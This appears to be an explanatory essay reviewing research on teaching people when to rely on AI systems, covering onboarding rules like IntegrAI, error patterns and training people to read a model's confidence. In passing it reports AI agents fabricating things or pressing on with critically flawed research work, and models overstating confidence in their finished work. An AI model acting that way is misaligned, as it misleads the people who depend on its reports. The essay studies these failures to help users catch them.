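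Fifty of the workers went through nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two contrasting examples from the edge of the area, along with words typical of it, and wrote a rule in their own words. In the test that followed, the AI was right on seven questions and wrong on eight. The workers' rules stayed on the screen during the test.

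Of the 50 taught workers, 25 identified the right topics, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" where the topic was musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Among 50 other workers whose examples came from LIME, an existing tool for explaining a model's predictions, only 14 identified the right topics.

Overall, teaching made almost no difference. The taught group scored 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones. Taught workers did better on the questions they kept for themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they gave to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). But only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which gave them an advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't show what teaching adds in ordinary work, where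 people can usually see the AI's answer.

Workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, and the other taught workers scored 53.5. The rules may have helped, or careful workers may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Even the workers with accurate rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI. The AI was perfect on the topics where they should have used it according to their rules, so they often didn't follow those rules.

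### How IntegrAI writes the rules

Since half the workers could not name the pattern, the next step was to have a computer name it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds areas where people rely on a machine wrongly and writes a rule for each.

The method starts with four pieces of information about each case, which are the right answer, the machine's answer, the answer a person gives alone, and whether a person working with the machine used its answer. In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. Twenty-five people supplied this information for 400 images, and the researchers then trained statistical models to estimate it for the rest.

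The algorithm next turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases lie close together. For photographs, Mozannar and colleagues used an embedding that puts pictures and text in the same space, so nearby pictures are likely to fit the same description. A region is everything within a certain distance of a central point, and the algorithm can give some dimensions more weight when it measures that distance.

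The best regions are those where a rule would prevent the most errors. For a region N, the gain is

G(N) = Σ (loss under the old habit − loss under the rule),

added up over the cases in N. If every error counts as a loss of 1, this is the number of errors avoided. Suppose that a region contains 40 invoices in foreign currencies. The bookkeeper usually follows the program on these and gets 16 wrong, but she would get only nine wrong by herself. The rule "ignore the program" then has a gain of seven. If she already ignored the program on such invoices, the gain would be zero, however bad the program was. IntegrAI therefore looks for mistaken reliance, which is a narrower target than machine error and a better one for teaching.

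The algorithm searches for the most valuable region twice, once with the rule "use the machine" and once with "ignore it", and keeps the better result. It then looks for another region that improves on the existing rules. Designers can limit a region's size and set the minimum gain and the share of its cases that must fit the rule.

A language model then describes each region, starting with 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The algorithm looks for counterexamples by finding the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model uses both to revise the description. In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description covered the highway, the darkness and the weather but left out the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After a counterexample showing a busy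 city street, later versions described the road as uncongested. Outside cases can also make a description more specific. With them, the language model described a set of pictures containing apples as "apple" instead of "fruit".

A rule can reduce errors on average without marking the true boundary of a weakness. To test how well IntegrAI finds these boundaries, the researchers planted regions where a simulated person or machine did especially well or badly, then compared them with the regions IntegrAI found. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce, IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images. Three competing methods scored no higher than 0.11 on any of these.

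Trainees first practise the task and read a *human-AI card*. The card gives the average accuracy of the machine and of people, describes the data the machine learned from, and lists the machine's accuracy on some broad groups of cases. It draws partly on a 2019 study by Carrie Cai and others, who asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI system before using it. Trainees then take one lesson per region. In each lesson, the trainee solves a case with the machine's answer in view, finds out whether she and the machine were right, and reads the rule for the region, with accuracy figures and more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

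### What the lessons changed

Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in the blurred photographs with help from an object-detection program. Each condition had 50 people, who each judged 20 images. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions on 14 subjects with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022 that also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Some participants saw live recommendations during the test on whether to use the machine's answer. The table shows average accuracy.

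| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with machine, after the card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card, lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Card and live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card and practice with feedback, but no rules | 80.4% | not tested |

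On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over the card alone, a statistically significant difference after adjusting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People who had taken the lessons were also faster (5.9 seconds per image against 7.8) and pressed the button to use the machine's answer more often (25.5% of the time against 16.5%). More use of the machine cannot explain the improvement by itself, because the machine and the people were about equally accurate. Following it more often at random would have left accuracy near 79%.

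The lessons may have taught people when to use the machine, but they may also have made people better at spotting traffic lights, since trainees learned the right answer for each practice image. IntegrAI's researchers could not separate the two effects because they did not test how well trainees spotted traffic lights without the machine after the lessons. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) showed that a tutorial can improve people's own skill at a task. Its tutorials taught people to recognise fake hotel reviews by cues that a machine-learning model had picked up, such as the tendency of people who invent a stay to name the city instead of particular places. All the tutorials raised people's unaided accuracy, two of them significantly, but only to about 60%, while the models scored above 85%.

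It is also unclear whether the written rules mattered. The group that practised with feedback but saw no rules scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the card alone. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that familiarity with the task does not explain the whole benefit. But the practice group scored only 2.2 points below the group given the full lessons, and with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points, that gap could easily be chance. The practice group's examples also came from a different method of finding regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

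Some of the rules described regions too broadly to help trainees decide when to ignore the program. One region consisted of scenes of "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which describes almost any road photograph. Another covered daytime and night-time scenes with several cars, traffic lights and signs. Trainees may have learned more from the pictures that came with the rules, or from practice.

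Every group of participants read the card, so these experiments measure what the lessons added to it, not the effect of onboarding as a whole. The card already included some failure patterns, such as that the program was right on 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. Someone trying to find out whether an image contains a traffic light can't apply these figures directly, although she could infer that the program misses lights more often than it invents them. The researchers listed groups of images that differed significantly from the average but did not correct for the number of groups they had tested, and they acknowledged that many might not have survived a correction.

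On exam questions, the lessons made no difference. People given live recommendations without lessons had the lowest team score, 5.2 points below the card-only group, though the difference was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.101). They also took six seconds longer per question. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* nevertheless reported, as a general result, that telling people when to trust the AI without training them made them do worse. In that article, Mozannar suggests that the advice confuses people and that they dislike being told what to do. On the traffic-light task, however, people who saw only the card and live recommendations scored 81.4%, higher than the card-only group, though not significantly.

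Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the lessons did not help on exam questions. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes contained signs of uncertainty, which warned even people who had no training. The model was also about 20 points more accurate than people working alone. As with the stronger invoice program in the first section, knowing where the machine is weak doesn't help people who are even less accurate in those areas.

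*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* reports a clearer case of people who knew about a weakness and could not act on it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong asked 225 online workers to classify 30 items each. A third of the workers had no help, and the others had a mock AI that was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 40% of items in one weak group and 20% in another. Half of those with the AI also saw a warning that gave the AI's accuracy whenever an item belonged to a weak group. The warnings appeared during the task, so the experiment tested whether people can use this kind of information but did not test training.

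The results depended on the task. With bird photographs, wrong answers shown without a warning misled people about two kinds of woodpecker they could otherwise tell apart, and the warning brought their accuracy back up. With hotel reviews, the warning did not improve accuracy in either weak group. Each review was either genuine or fake, so in the weaker group people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but they apparently did not realize this or were unwilling to do it. With satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and the warnings made no significant difference. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the warnings than with the AI alone in any of the three tasks.

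### Finding patterns that are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went back to the exam-question result to find out which step had failed. They began with whether GPT-3.5 had any patterns worth teaching, and proposed two measures. The first, *coverage*, is the share of all the machine's errors that fall within a pattern:

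coverage = errors within the pattern / all errors.

The second, the *error ratio*, compares wrong and right answers within the pattern:

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern.

A useful pattern covers many of the machine's errors and has a high error ratio. "Hard problems" may cover most of the errors, but it also includes many problems the machine solves, so the warning would often be false. A very narrow pattern can have a high error ratio but come up too rarely to be worth remembering. Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the machine is wrong at least one time in three. They note that a hospital might want warnings at a lower ratio.

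Grouping questions by existing labels, such as the school subject, showed that teachable patterns did exist. On the health questions in the same exam collection, two subjects passed the threshold and together covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. On the mathematics questions, all the subjects passed, so the patterns covered every error. But teaching those patterns amounts to telling people to distrust GPT-3.5 on mathematics generally, which doesn't help them decide which mathematics questions to trust it on.

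The researchers then tested whether four automated methods could find these patterns in several language models' errors without the labels. Another model rated how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. IntegrAI never averaged above 3.25, and its basic form scored 2.4 on GPT-3.5's mathematics errors. According to the researchers, descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important and can mislead. For instance, IntegrAI described abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning".

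A much simpler method usually did better. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. The basic form of this method scored between 2.9 and 4.5. Poor descriptions may therefore be part of why the lessons on exam questions failed. However, the ratings measure only whether a method found the known patterns. A method that also produced several false patterns would not score lower, but people would have to learn those too.

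Anyone who checks enough groups of cases will find some with many errors by chance, and a course based on these false patterns could teach people to avoid a machine on cases where it is no worse than usual. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) developed a stricter check that uses randomly shuffled versions of each property as decoys. In a controlled test, where a language model had to find a code by looking things up across several tables, the check confirmed five related patterns, all showing more errors when the task needed more lookups. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing method found groups with high error rates, but the stricter check confirmed none of the properties the researchers tested. Other properties might still have mattered.

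Methods for finding weaknesses have improved since IntegrAI. *EvalTree* (2025) arranges a model's capabilities in a tree and looks for weak branches. Its researchers split each set of questions in two, used one part to find weaknesses and measured the model's performance on the other. The model scored lower on held-out questions in the weak areas EvalTree identified than in those found by competing methods. This resembles the stability test described in the last section, but both parts came from the same period, so it cannot show whether a weakness will last. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new tests to search for recurring failures, and found a broader range than fixed benchmarks reveal. Neither project taught people about the weaknesses it found.

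### Predicting errors as a test of teaching

Stringham and colleagues also questioned how Mozannar and colleagues had measured success. A student may learn that GPT-3.5 is unreliable on a certain kind of question and still use its answer because she doesn't know the answer herself. Team accuracy would then not improve, even though she had learned where the model is unreliable. They proposed testing whether people can predict when the machine will fail.

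In their study, 20 people each looked at 20 exam questions and recorded whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, taken from the IntegrAI study, and answered the same questions again. Eighteen participants improved. The average improvement was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). Participants without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 points on average, and those with one gained 11.

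The lessons that had not changed team accuracy thus seem to have changed what people expected. But everyone answered the same questions twice, and without an untrained group, it is unclear how much people would have improved just by thinking about the questions again. The participants were doctoral students from the researchers' network and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Other people might therefore find the lessons harder to use.

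The scoring is a more serious problem. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response to these was apparently "uncertain". Accuracy on them rose from 0% to 63% after the lesson, but nobody could have known beforehand which questions the descriptions would leave out. The reported total of 800 responses works out to 20 per person per round, so these five questions seem to have been a quarter of the test. If so, they added about 16 points to the average score, which could be most of the improvement. A caption in the paper also suggests the researchers scored answers against the taught guidelines instead of GPT-3.5's actual results. In that case, the study shows people learned the guidelines, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict real errors.

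The results by subject show what can go wrong when people apply a short description to a new question.

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects on which people improved, but none of the four on which they got worse (anatomy and the last three in the table). Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions too broadly. Participants had learned that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, for example, and may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. Before the lesson they expected it to fail on 16 of those questions, and afterwards on only three. A vague rule can therefore be worse than none, because it can lead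 people to trust a model where they had been right to doubt it. A course could reduce the problem by including examples that seem to fit a rule but don't.

Testing whether trainees can predict the machine's errors is still useful, because it shows whether they failed to learn the lesson or learned it but couldn't apply it. If they cannot predict errors on new questions, the instructor should change the lesson. If they can but the team does no better, they may lack the skill to replace the machine's answer, and they need another source of help. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that how to guide such people remains an open problem.

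### What is left to teach about stronger models

More accurate models have fewer patterns of this kind. Stringham and colleagues compared models on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems grouped by the skill each requires. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still get no warning about the other 88.8% of GPT-4o's errors.

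The possible gain in accuracy is smaller still. Let E be the machine's overall error rate, c the pattern's coverage, ρ its error ratio, and h the person's accuracy on cases within the pattern. If she stops using the machine on those cases and answers them herself, team accuracy changes by

gain = cE × [h(1 + 1/ρ) − 1/ρ],

assuming that she would otherwise have followed the machine. At an error ratio of 0.5, the machine is still right two times in three, so she gains only if she is right more often than that. Suppose that a model is wrong on 10% of problems and has one pattern with 11.2% coverage. A person who never makes a mistake on that kind of problem gains 1.1 points by avoiding the model there, and a person who is right 80% of the time gains less than half a point. For a weaker model that is wrong on 20% of problems, with patterns covering 37.6% of its errors, the same two people would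 gain 7.5 and 3.0 points.

These calculations may somewhat understate the prospects for teaching. The researchers left one skill out of their charts because accuracy on it was 0%, but a kind of problem that a model always gets wrong would be the easiest to teach. Grouping the problems differently might also reveal patterns that the school-skill labels miss. Lowering the threshold would bring in more patterns, but people would have more to remember and would get more false warnings.

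GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and people give current models much harder work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined eight combinations of models and supporting software on 100 research tasks. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The paper sorted their failures into 45 patterns. The largest group with a common cause combined three related patterns and made up 13.0% of all recorded failures, so the errors were again widely scattered. In one example from this group, an agent goes ahead with work that has a critical flaw.

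The most frequent patterns overlapped heavily between systems, and four were among the top ten for every system, so a lesson about one might still be useful after a switch to another. The systems differed most in how often they fabricated things, so training on fabrication would need to be specific to each system.

These failures also require a different kind of lesson. In the traffic-light and exam experiments, people learned to look at a case and decide whether to use the machine. Someone who hands a research project to an agent can't tell from the assignment whether the agent will ignore a critical flaw, so she needs to learn what to check in the finished work. Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the recorded failures, so code that runs without errors is weak evidence that the research is sound. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* did not involve teaching anyone, so it did not test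 whether people can learn to catch such failures.

Keeping the lessons up to date would also take work. Mozannar told MIT News that training has to change as the model and its users change, and that a shortage of data is the main limit on his method. IntegrAI needs new data on the machine after each update, and on people if their habits have changed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject as they work, rather than only giving them a summary beforehand.

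## Teaching people how far to believe a machine's own confidence

A list of failure patterns covers only some of a machine's errors, and very few of a stronger model's. Many systems give a confidence percentage with each answer, or will when asked. If the bookkeeper knew how to interpret that number, she could apply one lesson to every invoice, including those that fit no pattern. How much the lesson helps depends on how well she can learn it and how informative the number is.

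### Estimates before, during and after a task

*Machine self-assessment* is a machine's own estimate of whether it will succeed or has succeeded. A program that answers yes or no usually gives this estimate as a confidence score beside the answer. Agents built on language models work through many steps, so they can be asked at more points. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the probability of success at three stages of a programming task. Before the work, the model could read the problem and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change to the code.

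People would use these estimates for different decisions. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile a year of accounts. She could use an estimate beforehand to decide whether to hand over the job, one halfway through to decide whether to stop it, and one at the end to decide how carefully to check the result.

The term "self-assessment" is slightly misleading. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate run of the same model make the estimates, and a different model might have made them equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two language models to predict which questions each of them would get right, and neither model predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. A machine's statement about its own reliability is therefore evidence, but it has no special authority.

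### What a correction can and cannot recover

Calibration means that stated confidence equals the success rate. *Discrimination* means that right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

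A machine can be much too confident on average and still be fairly good at judging which problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate the probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen conjecture it settled had about a 71% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen one it didn't. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician who took the percentages literally would have expected about 54 solutions, but could still have used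 them to decide which conjectures to try first, since the success rate among those 17 was more than three times the rate among the rest. The gap between 62% and 10% probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because choosing problems with high estimates also tends to select estimates that are too high.

People can correct a steady bias in a machine's stated confidence if they know the machine's record. A person should follow the machine when its actual success rate at that level of confidence is higher than her own accuracy on the same cases. If she takes the stated confidence at face value, she compares that number with her own accuracy instead.

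Suppose the bookkeeper's program reports 90% confidence on a group of invoices but is right on only 70% of them, while she would be right on 80% alone. If she takes the 90% at face value, she follows the program and gets 70% right. If training has taught her that "90%" means 70% here, she keeps her own answers and gets 80% right. The training helps only because her own accuracy lies between the program's actual accuracy and its stated confidence. If she were right on only 60% of these invoices, she would do better to follow the program with or without the training. The benefit also depends on how often the program reports 90%. If it does so on a fifth of her invoices, the ten-point gain adds two points to her overall accuracy.

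Even after the correction, she cannot tell which 30% of the program's answers are wrong, because the wrong answers have the same score as the right ones. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUROC, and two answers that had the same score before it still have the same score afterwards. If her errors and the program's are independent, someone who always picked the right answer when she and the program disagreed would score 94%, but she cannot get from 80% to 94% by reinterpreting the program's score.

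Even a perfect correction for a model's overconfidence may do little to help people judge individual answers. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, was shown finished code changes and gave them an average 73% chance of being correct, when only 35% were. A standard statistical adjustment cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But the model's estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating correct changes from incorrect ones (an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.5 for guessing). The corrected estimates would therefore mostly be near 35%, which is right on average but of little use for judging a particular change.

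### How people learn to correct a biased score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn such corrections from experience. They recruited 200 people online and gave each 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them did not help, and participants could beat chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

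The AI was always right half the time, but Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to four versions of its confidence.

| Version | Scores at which the AI was probably right | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
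| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. People with the overconfident AI at first judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right, but only 19% in the last ten trials. Half of the participants finished the experiment within about nine minutes.

To explain the learning, the researchers assumed that people turn the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate that it is right, v:

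log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and w is sensitivity to the score. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person takes the score at face value. If w is negative, they treat high confidence as a bad sign. In the fitted model, the average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and so treated a stated 90% as about 89% and a stated 50% as about 65%.

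After each trial, she compares her estimate with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference is her prediction error, δ = g − v, and she adjusts both quantities in proportion to it:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × log(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, determine how much one result changes her b and w, and they can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose she has the average starting values and sees the overconfident AI make a mistake at 90% confidence. Her error is −0.89. With the rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this situation (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. She will then treat the AI's next stated confidence of 90% as about 82%.

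By the last trial, b in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. These participants treated a stated 60% as roughly 32%, whereas a newcomer would have treated it as 71%, but they still treated 90% as almost certain. They had learned which scores to distrust, which is more useful than discounting every score. They also learned most from the most informative results, as confident mistakes lowered baseline trust faster than successes restored it. The pattern was reversed with the underconfident AI.

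People found the reversed score much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. With the reversed score, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The people who did learn ended with a clearly negative w (−2.15 on average). The non-learners ended near zero, which means they had largely stopped using the score. They had begun with much the same expectations as the learners, but when the AI was wrong, they adjusted their sensitivity to its confidence about one thirtieth as fast. A reversed score contains as much information as the standard one, so the failure came from the learners. The failure matters in cases like the one Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez described, where the bookkeeper's best policy was to answer "yes" at the program's lower score whenever she leaned towards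 "yes" herself.

These conditions made learning easy. Li and Steyvers's published settings imply that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one more than 99% of the time. Even in the standard version, the AI was right on about 96% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence. This is why accuracy rose so much there, although the scores had no overall bias to correct. When scores are less informative, trainees learn less from each result, and short practice can mislead them. If a machine is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 15% of trainees who see ten such answers will find at least nine of them right, and may conclude that the score is accurate. With 50 examples, fewer than 1% would see 90% or more right.

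The participants also had no answers of their own to defend, and they got feedback on every trial. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to use a machine's confidence to predict when it is right, but it did not test whether they would rely on the machine more selectively at work.

### Knowing about a bias without deciding better

An earlier set of experiments did test decisions, with less encouraging results. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They were right 65.1% of the time alone, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

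In two experiments, each with 126 people, participants did ten tasks in a calibration phase, answered a survey about the AI, and then did 30 tasks without feedback. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback during the calibration phase either. In the second, the researchers trained them during that phase by telling them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and whether each of their final decisions was right. After the ten tasks, participants also learned how accurate they and the AI had been. The table shows how many people recognised the AI's bias, and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained from its advice in the 30 later tasks.

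| AI's average confidence | Recognised the bias, untrained | Recognised the bias, trained | Accuracy gained, untrained | Accuracy gained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | no bias | no bias | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Training made people far more likely to notice the bias, but it did not significantly improve their decisions. Since all three AIs were equally accurate, the group with the well-calibrated AI suggests how much a full correction could have helped. Untrained people with the overconfident AI gained 4.7 points less than that group, and training recovered less than one of those points.

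With the overconfident AI, trained people followed wrong advice less often (32%, down from 41%) but rejected right advice more often (80%, up from 73%). Their trust in the AI's predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on the survey scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They seem to have concluded that an AI that overstates its confidence must also be bad at the task.

The details of the training may have encouraged this. The training explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The feedback after each task told people only whether their own decision was right. With three cities to choose from, people who rejected the AI's answer and were wrong could not tell whether the AI had been right. They had only ten tasks to learn from, a fifth as many as Li and Steyvers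 provided. The comparison between trained and untrained people is also weaker than it looks, because the two groups took part in separate experiments, one after the other.

A trainer could try to avoid the confusion by teaching the accuracy rates directly, for example, "when the AI reports 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time, and you are right about 65% of the time". People would then have a reason to keep following the AI even though it overstates its confidence. The researchers did not test this wording.

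Another approach is to show people how accurate the model is on similar cases instead of its confidence score. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from census data whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the model's confidence in each prediction, while others saw its accuracy on similar individuals. To calculate that accuracy, the researchers trained a decision tree to group individuals according to the model's past mistakes. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 real ones, with feedback throughout.

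| Help | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. The model's overall accuracy was of little use to people.

The model was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these so that its confidence score and its accuracy on similar individuals were both low for four of them, a useful warning, and both high for the other four, which was misleading. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence score had 39% lower odds of following the wrong answers that came with a warning, but 2.8 times the odds of following the misleading ones. For people who saw the accuracy figure instead,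 the odds were 45% lower with a warning and 1.9 times as high when the figure was misleading. Fifty rounds of feedback did not remove this harm, and people could hardly have learned to correct for it, because a misleading high score looks the same as a justified one.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that information about a model's strengths and weaknesses calibrates trust slightly better than its confidence does, but the groups shown each type of information did not differ significantly. The researchers had also picked cases where both figures indicated that the model was more reliable than usual, or both indicated that it was less reliable. The experiment therefore compared two ways of presenting similar information, and could not show whether a record of a model's mistakes reveals unreliability that its confidence does not. People also saw the information during the task, so the results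 are better evidence of how people use it than of what they learned from practice.

### How well current models predict their own success

On short questions, the best models now assess themselves about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini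 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest.

The differences between leading models become clearer when the questions require searching through documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each. Even with only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. A user could learn to read 98% as 83%, but that wouldn't help her tell which answers were more likely to be right. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Its answers with a confidence of 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time, while those in the 80s were right only 65% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, accuracy in the 90%-or-more group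 fell to 88.9%, with almost the same stated confidence. The study is small, and an audit found that its automatic marking had rejected some correct answers, so the real overconfidence may be smaller.

On long tasks, overconfidence is usually much greater. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 programming problems that typically require changes to several files.

| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
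|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work than beforehand, although one would expect seeing it to help. The differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the problem is. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution required an exact setting that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy piece of code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

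Estimates made during the work were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell between the checkpoints on 97% of the problems, whether or not it went on to solve them. But in Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, several earlier Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through programming problems. The bookkeeper therefore should not treat rising confidence as good news, or falling confidence as a reason to stop an agent, unless she has seen that agent's record.

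Changing the prompt can sometimes get more information out of a model. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence by about the same amount for good and bad code, a correction a user could have made herself. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered theirs more for bad code, although with only 100 problems these differences could be due to chance.

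Models were still overconfident in more recent tests. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before tasks such as configuring systems and repairing software. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. These figures and the results on programming and mathematical conjectures come from different models and tests, so they do not show that task length alone causes overconfidence. Long tasks are also harder, and a model that succeeds less often has more room to overestimate itself.

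Models can learn from their failures too, with much the same limits as people. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. Half were within the model's ability. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models, began to turn down more contracts and made much more money. But most of the improvement came from general caution, and they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. Every model still overestimated its chances after failing repeatedly.

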